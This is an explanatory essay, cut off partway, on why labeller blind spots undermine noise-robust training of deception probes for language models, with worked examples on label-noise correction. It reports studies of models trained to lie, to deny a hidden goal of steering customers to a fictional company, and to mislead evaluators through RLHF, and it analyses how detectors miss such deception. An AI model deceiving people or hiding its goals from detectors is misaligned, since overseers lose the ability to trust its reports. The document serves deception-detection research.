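# Why systematic labeller blind spots defeat noise-robust training of deception detectors

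## Deception detectors and the labels they learn from

A deception detector is a classifier that scores how likely a language model's response is to be deceptive. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, increasingly run commands, send email and report on their own work. People cannot read everything the models produce, and a model's own report can't be relied on if the model may be misreporting, so researchers have spent several years building detectors to flag deceptive responses automatically.

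Most deception detectors learn from labelled examples. Researchers gather transcripts of a model's behaviour, a labeller (a person, a group or another AI system) marks each one honest or deceptive, and a training procedure fits the detector to these labels. Some of the labels will be wrong. If the errors are random, good statistical methods exist that can undo most of the damage. But if the labeller has a blind spot, a kind of deception it cannot recognise, and the errors all fall there, the detector can end up predicting what the labeller would say rather than whether the model deceived. The usual corrections may not fix this.

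### What counts as deception

A language model deceives when it asserts something that conflicts with what it represents as true, in order to mislead. This is close to the philosopher Bernard Williams's definition of a lie as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false and makes with the intention of deceiving the hearer about its content (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, 2008).

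An assertion does not have to be false to be a lie. In a Sartre story that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a prisoner sends his interrogators to a cemetery, believing that his comrade is hiding somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner's statement was true, but he still lied. Language models far more often say something false without lying, because they have learned something wrong or made a calculation error. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a simulation of an AI agent working over many rounds, an AI auditor classed a small arithmetic error as an honest mistake. It classed as falsification a figure ten times too large, which the agent had backed up with a false formula. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy by comparing a model's beliefs with the facts, and honesty by comparing its statements with its beliefs.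 Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest.

The label therefore depends heavily on what the model represents as true, which nobody can simply look up. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three kinds of evidence for this. The context may state the fact plainly, as when a tool has just returned a result that the model then misreports. The model may give one answer to a neutral question and the opposite answer when something in the prompt rewards it. Or its training may have required the belief. For example, they trained a model to steer business customers who asked about graphics processors towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny having any such goal. That model's denial is a lie, although the same words from an ordinary model would be honest.

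A model that gives a wrong answer when its internal states point to a better one is not necessarily lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on the internal states of two older models and compared the classifiers' outputs with the models' answers. The two disagreed mostly because one or the other was uncertain. Confident disagreement, which earlier work had described as the model "lying", was rare on two of the three sets of questions.

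Intent is even harder to determine. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, and they doubt that many published examples qualify. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not consider intent and look only for statements the model knows are false. Definitions also differ in scope, since the definition above excludes true statements chosen to mislead, while *DECOR* (2026) classifies concealment and vague framing as deception. Under any of these definitions, whether a response is deceptive depends partly on the model's internal state, but a labeller usually sees only text.

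### From activations to a score

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes activations as input, in the hope that they carry information the finished text lacks. Most probes use the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) takes this vector at the last token of the response, while other researchers average it over many tokens. Either way, each response becomes one vector $h$, typically of a few thousand numbers.

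The standard probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight, adds the products to a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training means choosing $w$ and $b$. Write $\tilde{y} = 1$ if the labeller marked the response deceptive and $\tilde{y} = 0$ if the labeller marked it honest. The loss on that response is

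$$\ell = -\big[\tilde{y}\,\log p(h) + (1-\tilde{y})\,\log(1 - p(h))\big]$$

and the training procedure looks for the weights that make the average loss smallest, usually with a penalty on large weights. A response marked deceptive costs 0.11 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1. Now suppose that the model lied and the labeller wrote "honest". The costs swap: a probe that scores the lie at 0.9 pays 2.30, and one that scores it at 0.1 pays 0.11. Nothing in the formula refers to what the model actually did.

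Hollinsworth and colleagues' largest probe is a small neural network that combines activations across many layers and tokens, but it too learns by matching labels. Some evidence suggests that training data matter at least as much as a probe's design. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published linear probes that differed mainly in their training data. In three tests, truth conflicted with another property that often accompanies it, such as obeying an instruction. All eight probes failed at least one of these tests.

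A detector flags a response when its score is above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of deceptive responses it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest responses it flags. AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the Bird Labs model's denials, the probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.997, and caught 94% of the lies while flagging 2% of the honest answers. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) got an AUROC of only 0.374 from a standard probe on one part of Ren and colleagues' benchmark, which means that it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. All three measures require labels for the test responses too, so errors in those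 labels carry over into the results.

### Where the labels come from

The obvious way to label a transcript is to have someone read it and judge whether it is deceptive. For *DECOR*, two specialists in AI deception each reviewed 600 scenarios. An AI judge is much faster than human review. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model the question, the tested model's written reasoning, its answer, the reference answer and a long rubric for telling deception from error. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software work, the judge received the user's request, the model's complete output and the criteria. The best of three candidate judges agreed with human labels on 94% of 100 responses.

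A researcher can also settle the label beforehand by telling the model to lie. Natarajan and colleagues presented the same true statement as the model's own words twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one, and trained a probe to tell which instruction preceded the statement. Such labels take little effort to produce and contain no clerical errors, but they record only the instruction. Smith and colleagues argue that a model told to play a liar may be doing something closer to acting, with no intent to fool anyone, and that some prompts may change what the model takes to be true. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise.

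The most laborious option is to build a setting in which the researchers know both the truth and what the model knows. Ren and colleagues wrote prompts that pressured a model to misstate a fact, and separately asked it about the same fact three times without pressure. They counted the answer under pressure as a lie if the other three answers agreed and it contradicted them. The automated version of this procedure matched hand checks of 150 examples 86.4% of the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts that themselves contain the evidence of falsehood, and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. They checked the labels against another AI judge, so the estimate would not include mistakes that the judge shared.

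Researchers can also train a model to deceive, as with Bird Labs, but the training may not produce a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examines seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to lie, and finds little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to represent it as green, or may have learned the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new models and verified the models' hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. They concede that this is circular, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection.

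Verdicts are attractive because a judge can mark any transcript, whereas the other methods only work on behaviour that a researcher has arranged. The deception people most want to catch happens unprompted during real work, where no one gave an instruction to lie or fixed the facts beforehand. Smith and colleagues see the appeal of such natural behaviour, since an agent's actions can reveal what it believed, but they expect it to be at least as hard to label as the artificial kind because there are many more innocent explanations to rule out.

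Labellers are likely to miss some deceptions. The Bird Labs denial is the clearest case, because even careful reading can't distinguish it from an honest denial in the same words. As Smith and colleagues point out, a judge that relies on the model's written reasoning will label as benign every deception that the model does not spell out there. Labellers are also likely to miss falsehoods that they share. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested models developed in China on 90 politically sensitive questions, and considered the case where only other Chinese models were available as judges. They assumed that such judges would accept the false answers, and took their own labels from an American model.

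People sometimes miss evidence of deception that is present in the text. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin et al., 2026), members of the public questioned two AI agents, one of which had permission to deceive them. Players picked the deceiver in 56.6% of 415 finished games, against 50% for guessing. The deceiver's replies were shorter, vaguer and less helpful, and a simple rule based on those cues was right 75.6% of the time. These were casual players rather than trained annotators, so the exact gap may not carry over to professional labelling.

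Labelling rules can also bias errors in one direction. Under Asad and colleagues' rubric, the judge returns "none" when the evidence does not clearly favour deception, and they warn in the rubric that "none" does not certify a response as correct or safe. Their analysis codes "none" as 0, the same label an openly honest answer gets. This rule is sensible if the aim is to avoid false accusations, but it also means that deception which leaves no evidence in the transcript is recorded as honesty. Agreement between labellers is a weak check on this error, since two labellers who miss the same deception will agree. Asad and colleagues state that agreement between their judges is not accuracy, because no true label exists for those responses.

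### Two datasets with the same error count

This made-up example holds the number of errors fixed and changes only which transcripts are mislabelled. There are 10,000 transcripts, of which 8,000 are honest and 2,000 deceptive. The labeller marks every honest transcript correctly, but catches only 1,500 of the deceptive ones and misses the other 500.

In dataset A the 500 are a random quarter of the deceptive transcripts, as if the labeller had recognised every deception but a faulty form had lost one mark in four. In dataset B they are all the deceptions of one kind, and the labeller catches all the rest. Suppose that kind is false denials of a hidden goal, as in the Bird Labs case, and the other 1,500 are deceptions a reader can check, such as claiming that a test passed when the log shows that it failed.

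| | Dataset A: caught | Dataset A: missed | Dataset B: caught | Dataset B: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False denials of a hidden goal (500) | about 375 | about 125 | 0 | 500 |
| All other deceptions (1,500) | about 1,125 | about 375 | 1,500 | 0 |
| All deceptions (2,000) | 1,500 | 500 | 1,500 | 500 |

An ordinary audit compares labels with the truth and counts the mistakes without sorting them by kind, so it would show only the bottom row. The datasets are identical by that count. In both, 95% of labels are right, the labeller's recall is 75%, and about 6% of the transcripts marked honest (500 of 8,500) are deceptive.

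Some notation keeps the truth and the label apart. Let $x$ stand for a transcript together with the activations that the model produced while writing it. The labeller works from the text and the probe from the activations. $Y$ is the true label, 1 if the response really was deceptive and 0 if it was honest, and $\tilde{Y}$ is the observed label, the one the labeller wrote down. Two probabilities go with them:

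$$\eta(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid x), \qquad \tilde{\eta}(x) = P(\tilde{Y} = 1 \mid x)$$

The first, $\eta$, is the chance that $x$ is truly deceptive, which a deception detector should estimate. The second, $\tilde{\eta}$, is the chance that $x$ is labelled "deceptive", which is what the training data show. In both dataset A and dataset B, $\eta$ averages 0.20 and $\tilde{\eta}$ averages 0.15 over all 10,000 transcripts.

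The two datasets differ at the level of single transcripts. In dataset A, every deception had the same one-in-four chance of being missed, so $\tilde{\eta}(x) = 0.75\,\eta(x)$ for every transcript $x$. In dataset B, $\tilde{\eta}(x) = 0$ when the model denies having a hidden goal, whether or not it is lying, and $\tilde{\eta}(x) = \eta(x)$ for every other transcript.

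## Random labelling errors and labeller blind spots

Dataset A and dataset B differ in what the chance of a wrong label depends on, and statisticians classify labelling errors the same way. In the simplest model, every transcript has the same chance of being mislabelled. In a more general model, that chance may depend on whether the response was actually deceptive, and in the most general, it may depend on anything in the transcript.

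### Three models of labelling error

Under symmetric error, every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong:

$$P(\tilde{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, x) = P(\tilde{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, x) = \varepsilon$$

A labeller who knows every answer but hits the wrong key on one transcript in twenty produces errors like this, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The chance that a transcript gets the label "deceptive" is then $\tilde{\eta}(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\eta(x) + \varepsilon\,(1-\eta(x))$, which rearranges to

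$$\tilde{\eta}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the errors move $\tilde{\eta}$ towards one half but never across it, so a response that is probably deceptive is still probably labelled deceptive.

Class-dependent error has two rates, one for each true class:

$$P(\tilde{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, x) = \rho_1, \qquad P(\tilde{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, x) = \rho_0$$

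Dataset A has class-dependent errors, with $\rho_1 = 0.25$ and $\rho_0 = 0$. For errors of this kind, $\tilde{\eta}(x) = \rho_0 + (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,\eta(x)$, so if the two rates sum to less than 1, a response that is more likely to be deceptive is also more likely to be labelled deceptive. Symmetric and class-dependent errors are both random in the sense used here, because nothing about the transcript other than its true class affects them.

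Instance-dependent error lets both rates vary with the transcript:

$$P(\tilde{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, x) = \rho_1(x), \qquad P(\tilde{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, x) = \rho_0(x)$$

In dataset B, $\rho_1(x)$ is 1 for false denials of a hidden goal and 0 for every other deception. The instance-dependent model includes the other two models as special cases, along with many other error patterns, so you can infer very little about the harm an error does from the fact that it is instance-dependent.

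The harm from labelling errors depends on where they fall. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks on artificial data with up to ten classes and corrupted the labels in several ways. Uniform errors did little damage until a tipping point, which their theory puts at 90% wrong labels for ten classes. Until then, the correct label is still the most common because the wrong ones are spread over nine alternatives. With two classes there is only one alternative, so the tipping point is 50%. But when they put the errors on the examples furthest from any class boundary, which are the clearest examples of their class, accuracy fell markedly with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong, because enough wrong labels in one place create a new boundary that the network learns.

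### When most of the labels are wrong

A yes-or-no classifier makes the fewest mistakes if it flags a response whenever the chance of deception is above one half. The best predictor of the true label therefore flags $x$ when $\eta(x) > \tfrac{1}{2}$, and the best predictor of the observed label flags $x$ when $\tilde{\eta}(x) > \tfrac{1}{2}$. With enough data and a flexible enough detector, ordinary training approaches the best predictor of the observed label. This does no harm on responses where the two predictors agree.

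A blind spot is a recognisable kind of deception that the labeller marks honest more often than not, so $\rho_1(x) > \tfrac{1}{2}$ throughout it. Suppose the activations make it practically certain that such a response is deceptive, and take $\eta(x) = 1$. Then $\tilde{\eta}(x) = 1 - \rho_1(x)$, which is less than one half, so the best guess about the label is "honest" even though the best guess about the truth is "deceptive".

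Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, give a measure of how much a noisy label reveals about the true one at each point, which they call relative signal strength. For two classes it is

$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \max\left\{\frac{\tilde{\eta}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}},\; 0\right\}$$

The denominator measures how far the true label's probability is from one half, and the numerator does the same for the assigned label. The ratio is positive if both probabilities are on the same side of one half and negative if they are on opposite sides, in which case the formula replaces it with 0. Zhu and colleagues prove that, ignoring ties, the measure is positive exactly where the two best predictors agree, and use it to bound the error of any classifier trained on such labels.

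The values for the two datasets are easy to work out if we assume that the activations settle whether each response is deceptive:

| | $\eta$ | $\tilde{\eta}$ | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest responses, both datasets | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All deceptions, dataset A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Visible deceptions, dataset B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden deceptions, dataset B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For dataset A the calculation is $(0.75 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.5$. For the hidden deceptions in dataset B it is $(0 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = -1$, which becomes 0. Averaged over all 10,000 transcripts, dataset B scores higher than dataset A, 0.95 to 0.90. The average is a poor summary of dataset B because its labels are perfect on nearly all transcripts but useless on the hidden deceptions.

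The word "recognisable" in the definition matters too. Suppose dataset B also contains 1,500 honest denials in the same words as the 500 false ones, and the detector sees only text. One in four denials is then a lie, so $\eta$ is 0.25 for every denial and the best guess is already "honest". Relative signal strength is 2, which looks favourable, but the detector misses every lie, and correct labels would not change its verdicts. A probe can help here only if activations separate the false denials from the honest ones, which is also when wrong labels do avoidable damage.

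### Testing the definition on harder cases

Dataset A has no blind spot, because the labeller catches about three in four deceptions of each kind. Many people would still call its errors biased, since the labeller misses some deceptions but never labels an honest response deceptive. These errors matter for borderline responses. If the activations leave a 60% chance that a response is deceptive, the chance of a "deceptive" label is $0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.45$, and the two best predictors give different answers. Anyone who knows the miss rate can correct this by lowering the cut-off on $\tilde{\eta}$ from 0.5 to 0.375. In dataset B, no cut-off can separate the false denials from the honest responses, because $\tilde{\eta}$ is 0 for both.

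Suppose a labeller misses 30% of deceptions about test results and 70% of deceptions about the model's own goals. Both errors are systematic because they depend on the content and would recur in a new batch. But most deceptions about test results still get the right label, and relative signal strength there is 0.4. For deceptions about goals, the ratio is −0.4, so relative signal strength is 0. Calling both "systematic error" would lump together a problem that more data can overcome and one where more data makes a detector more confident in the wrong answer. If three such labellers judge each transcript independently and the majority decides, the miss rate falls from 30% to about 22% for test results but rises from 70% to about 78% for goals.

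The labeller does not have to miss every deception of a kind, so a given number of errors can do more harm than dataset B suggests. If the same 500 errors were spread over 980 deceptions of one kind, a miss rate of 51%, the detector would misclassify almost half of all the deceptions in the dataset.

The one-half mark applies only to detectors that answer yes or no. A detector that outputs a score can sometimes do better. If the labeller labels 30% of deceptions about goals "deceptive" and never gives honest responses that label, a detector that learned these frequencies would still score the deceptions higher, and a low enough threshold would catch them. This fails if the labeller calls honest responses "deceptive" just as often, as happens when the labeller is suspicious of the wrong things.

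Random errors can also cluster by chance. Suppose that a dataset has only five deceptions of some kind, and the labeller misses each with probability 0.25, as in dataset A. At least three of the five will be mislabelled about 10% of the time. A detector trained on that dataset may well go wrong on those responses, but the labeller has no blind spot, because the definition concerns probabilities and the next hundred examples would show a miss rate of about 25%. The cause of the pattern in the labels doesn't matter, so a faulty form can create a blind spot too. If the form loses 80% of the "deceptive" marks on transcripts about tax and works normally elsewhere, most deceptive tax transcripts will be mislabelled however many are added. If the form instead fails on Tuesdays, and Tuesday's transcripts are like all the others, the errors are random.

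With several labellers, it also matters who makes the error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labelling error into three parts, which come from the item, one annotator's stable tendencies, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. In the paper's example of item error, two annotators both call a false claim about coffee and depression "unverifiable", and do so again when asked a second time. The error comes from the annotator's own tendencies when one person keeps getting a medical claim wrong while a colleague with medical knowledge gets it right. The paper also found evidence of all three parts in a real dataset on whether one sentence follows from another.

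One labeller's quirk usually does less harm than an error all the labellers share. If five labellers each take a random fifth of the transcripts, and one of them never recognises a false denial, the dataset's miss rate for false denials is 20% and relative signal strength is 0.6. Comparing labellers would also reveal the problem. But if that person labels all the questions about goals, the dataset will miss every false denial about goals. If all five labellers share the error, neither reassigning the work nor taking a vote will correct it.

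Finally, a labeller may mark an honest response as deceptive because of how it sounds, for instance hesitant or evasive. If the labeller does this most of the time for some kind of response, $\eta$ is near 0, $\tilde{\eta}$ is above one half, and relative signal strength is again 0. The mathematics mirrors that of a blind spot, but the result is false alarms, so the term "blind spot" is best kept for missed deception. False alarms are also easier to find, because someone who rechecks the transcripts marked deceptive will come across them, whereas the missed deceptions in dataset B are among 8,500 transcripts marked honest.

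### What people miss when they judge lies

The closest large body of evidence on whether real labellers have blind spots comes from psychology. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or aids. They were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61.34% of truths but only 47.55% of lies.

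So judges miss 52% of lies on average, slightly more than half. Different patterns of error could produce that average. Judges might miss every lie with a probability of 0.52, which would be class-dependent error, or they might reliably catch nearly half of all lies and never catch the rest. In the first case, the labels would still carry some information, because judges call lies deceptive more often (48%) than they call truths deceptive (39%). But if judges missed a particular kind of lie 70% of the time, they would call it deceptive only 30% of the time, less often than an ordinary truth, and a detector trained on their verdicts would learn to rank such lies as more honest than honest statements.

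Bond and DePaulo report that people who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, against 54.0% with sound and picture. Within experiments that varied preparation, judges found planned statements more believable and were worse at telling which were lies, although comparisons between studies were mixed. Speakers with a strong reason to be believed were believed less, including honest ones. These effects are a few percentage points at most. Much of the variation between studies came from how suspicious the judges were. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to accuse more truth-tellers. The typical judge heard a stranger speak for under a minute, so these rates should not be applied to an annotator who has a transcript and hours to study it.

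Hartwig and Bond (2011) conclude in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* that people rarely use the wrong cues, and that lie detection fails mainly because liars give so little away. They correlated cues with the judgments people actually made, and found that the cues that led people to judge someone a liar overlapped substantially with the cues that accompany lying. For example, judges distrusted statements with few details, and lies do have somewhat fewer. Eye contact was only weakly correlated with judgments (−0.15), even though avoiding it was the most commonly reported sign of lying in 51 of 58 countries in a worldwide survey. Avoiding eye contact is not a valid sign of lying, and judges who relied on it would miss every liar with a steady gaze.

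This is good evidence against the idea that blind spots come from using cues poorly, but weak cues can also cause them. Even a judge who uses weak cues perfectly will catch the liars who show them and miss the ones who don't, so the misses will be concentrated among lies that look like truths. Hartwig and Bond's conclusion may not extend to text written by AI. The *RogueAI* players, for example, made poor use of the cues in the agents' replies.

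In *Acoustic-Prosodic and Lexical Cues to Deception and Trust*, Chen, Levitan and colleagues (2020) studied which lies people believe. They took 5,340 recorded answers to biographical questions, half of them lies, and had three people judge each one. Accuracy was 49.93%. Of 31 features that made listeners suspicious, 20 were more common in lies, which fits Hartwig and Bond's finding. The mismatches were mostly in how people sounded. Listeners trusted fast talkers, although speed did not predict honesty, and they trusted voices whose pitch peaked higher and varied more, although both features were more common in lies. They also failed to notice that words such as "always" and "never" were more common in true answers.

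The lies that listeners believed tended to be shorter, louder and faster, with fewer "um"s. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier that could predict the listeners' verdicts on answers from speakers who were not in its training data. On answers where all three listeners agreed, it scored 66.1 on a scale that weights both verdicts equally, against about 45 for guessing. A classifier that used the same features to predict actual lies scored only 55.5, though the researchers had not tuned it and their earlier work had done better. These results show only a pattern, since the content of an answer also affects whether listeners believe it.

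The strength of the pattern can be estimated from the agreement between listeners, which was low. On average, they believed about 65% of the answers. If each had decided independently at that rate, all three would have believed about 27% of the answers, and the actual figure was 33%. So listeners shared some errors, but much of the variation was personal or accidental. The study compares averages between successful and unsuccessful lies and does not give a miss rate for particular kinds of lies, such as short and fluent ones. Since accuracy was at chance, listeners must have believed lies about as often as truths, roughly 65% of the time, so they very probably missed more than half of the fluent lies. But these results give little reason to think that listeners could detect the other lies.

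### Evaluators and models trained on their approval

People also struggle to judge AI output because developers often train models to win the approval of people like them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this training affected evaluators. The researchers tested two small models before and after the training, one answering questions about long passages and the other writing programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and the researchers had reliable correct answers for both tasks.

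Training made the models more convincing without making them noticeably more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a reward based on general user preferences, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The share accepted therefore rose above one half for question answering but stayed just below it for programming.

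Wen and colleagues gathered explanations from evaluators that show how the models' outputs changed after training. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for one answer, whereas before it might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people look for first, and wrong programs now passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator typically wrote. Evaluators missed these errors even though they spent slightly more time on programs and wrote slightly more tests than before. The problem was widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, making more errors than before. A model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

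This is the best evidence here that evaluators can share errors, that these errors can depend on the content, and that error rates can exceed one half. It also means that a labeller's miss rate can change from one model to the next. If a team finds that its annotators catch most failures in one model's output, it can't assume the same for the next model if training on approval has favoured whatever the annotators overlook.

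But the study measured wrong answers, which need not be lies. Both models had about seven billion parameters, small even for 2024, and may well have represented their wrong answers as correct. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe similar to one that had detected deliberately sabotaged code almost perfectly in earlier work, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. This result is what we would expect if the model did not represent its programs as wrong, although the probe may simply have transferred badly. The same weaknesses in evaluators would presumably also help a model pass off answers it represented as wrong, but nobody in this experiment had to label answers from such a model.

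## Robust losses and noise-rate correction

Simple arithmetic can correct for a labeller's random errors when the error rates are known. A suitable loss can sometimes remove the need to know them. Both approaches have proofs, but dataset B violates one of the conditions each proof requires.

### Correction with known rates

With class-dependent errors, the label "deceptive" goes to the deceptions that the labeller catches and to the honest responses that the labeller wrongly accuses. For a miss rate $\rho_1$ and a false-alarm rate $\rho_0$, this means $\tilde{\eta}(x) = (1-\rho_1)\,\eta(x) + \rho_0\,(1-\eta(x))$, which simplifies to the earlier $\rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,\eta(x)$. Solving for the true probability gives

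$$\eta(x) = \frac{\tilde{\eta}(x) - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

For dataset A, the correction is to divide the probe's score by 0.75. A probe trained on those labels learns to give clear deceptions a score of 0.75, which the division turns into 1.

The division works whenever the two rates sum to less than 1. If a labeller missed 70% of deceptions at random and never labelled an honest response deceptive, the correction would still recover $\eta$, but it would multiply any estimation error in $\tilde{\eta}$ by 3.3. So the correction can handle a miss rate above one half if the rate is known and is the same for every deception.

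Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), build the correction into the loss, so that training aims at $\eta$ directly. They replace the loss on each label with a mixture of the losses on both labels:

$$\hat{\ell}(p, \tilde{y}) = \frac{(1-\rho_{1-\tilde{y}})\,\ell(p,\tilde{y}) - \rho_{\tilde{y}}\,\ell(p,1-\tilde{y})}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

In dataset A, the loss on a response labelled honest is unchanged, and the loss on one labelled deceptive becomes $[\ell(p,1) - 0.25\,\ell(p,0)]/0.75$. For a deception that the probe scores at 0.9, the corrected logistic loss is −0.627 if the labeller caught it and 2.303 if the labeller missed it. The labelling errors cancel on average, because the expected loss is $0.75 \times (-0.627) + 0.25 \times 2.303 = 0.105$, the same as the ordinary loss on a correctly labelled deception.

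A simpler version weights mistakes differently depending on the observed label. For dataset A, the weights are 0.625 for responses labelled deceptive and 0.375 for those labelled honest. The "deceptive" label gets more weight because it is always right in dataset A, whereas a response labelled "honest" may be deceptive.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this method to many classes and added a second method, forward correction, which adjusts the model's prediction for the labeller's error rates before comparing it with the label. For dataset A, a score of $p$ becomes a predicted label frequency of $0.75p$. If the probe gives a deception a score of 1, the predicted frequency of the label "deceptive" is 75%, which matches the data, so the score does not have to fall to fit the labeller's misses.

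They tested both corrections on labels they had corrupted themselves. For film reviews, they flipped 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other. For handwritten digits, they relabelled 60% of the examples of some digits as a similar-looking digit. They did the same for 100 kinds of image, always choosing the wrong label from the same group of related kinds. The table gives percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test data for networks that learned word representations, digits and images.

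| | No added errors | Errors, ordinary loss | Errors, forward correction, true rates | Errors, forward correction, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.7 | 58.1 | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| Digits | 97.9 | 53.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| 100 kinds of image | 68.5 | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

Correction with the true noise rates recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on digits and images, even though most labels in the affected classes were wrong. Correction with estimated rates did much worse, except on film reviews, where the rates are easier to estimate because there are only two classes.

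Forward correction also helped little with real labelling errors. On a million clothing photographs with naturally noisy labels, it raised accuracy from 68.94% to 69.84%, using noise rates taken from 50,000 photographs that had both a noisy and a curated label. Further training on those curated labels raised accuracy to 80.38%. The correction may have helped so little because it assumes that errors depend only on the true class, and real errors need not.

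### The same corrections on dataset B

Patrini and colleagues estimate the rates without any labels known to be correct. They assume that each class has "perfect examples", whose true class is certain, and that a model trained on the noisy labels can learn how often each label occurs for a given example. The label frequencies at a perfect example give the error rates for its class. To find a perfect example of deception, you pick the response with the highest predicted chance of the label "deceptive".

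In dataset A, the response most likely to be labelled "deceptive" can be any clear deception. It gets that label 75% of the time, so the method correctly estimates a miss rate of 25%. In dataset B, the response is a visible deception, which is always labelled "deceptive", so the estimated miss rate is zero. Patrini and colleagues mostly use the 97th percentile of the predictions instead of the maximum, but visible deceptions make up 15% of dataset B, so the response at that percentile is also a visible deception. The method takes the response least likely to be labelled "deceptive" as its perfect example of honesty, but this could easily be a hidden deception. The estimated false-alarm rate is therefore also zero, so the correction leaves the labels as they are.

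Dataset B has perfect examples, and a good enough model can learn its label frequencies. The method still fails because it assumes one miss rate for the whole class, so it applies the rate it correctly measures on visible deceptions to hidden ones.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues tune the noise rates in their experiments by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping those that do best on held-out data. This doesn't help either if the same labeller produced the held-out labels. An uncorrected detector can already predict every label in dataset B, so tuning would result in no correction.

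Now suppose that an audit has found the true average miss rate of 25%, and the team enters that. For hidden deceptions the correction gives $0/0.75 = 0$, and for visible ones it gives $1/0.75 = 1.33$, which is not a possible probability. The corrected loss has the same problem. Hidden deceptions always carry the label "honest", whose loss the correction leaves unchanged, so training still pushes their scores to 0. Visible deceptions always carry the label "deceptive", and their corrected loss is

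$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,\ell(p,1) - \tfrac{1}{3}\,\ell(p,0)$$

As $p$ approaches 1, $\ell(p,0)$ grows without limit, so this loss falls without limit and training never converges. Forward correction is more stable, but it can predict at most a 75% chance that a visible deception is labelled "deceptive", while in the data every visible deception has that label.

From the impossible value of 1.33, the team can at least tell that the labeller misses some kinds of deception more often than others, though not which kinds. A labeller who missed each deception with probability 0.25 could not produce a large group of responses that are always labelled "deceptive".

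Knowing the rates for each kind of response would sometimes be enough. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the general version of the formula:

$$\eta(x) = \frac{\tilde{\eta}(x) - \rho_0(x)}{1 - \rho_0(x) - \rho_1(x)}$$

If the labeller misses 70% of deceptions about goals and never accuses honest responses, the formula correctly gives $0.3/0.3 = 1$ for those deceptions. For the hidden deceptions in dataset B, it gives $0/0$. Menon and colleagues note that when the two rates sum to 1, the observed label does not depend on the true label.

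### Losses that random errors do not move

The second approach looks for a loss whose best classifier is the same with or without the errors. The choice of loss matters for linear probes. Menon and colleagues recount a 2008 result by Long and Servedio that even symmetric errors can leave a linear classifier trained with a common type of convex loss little better than guessing.

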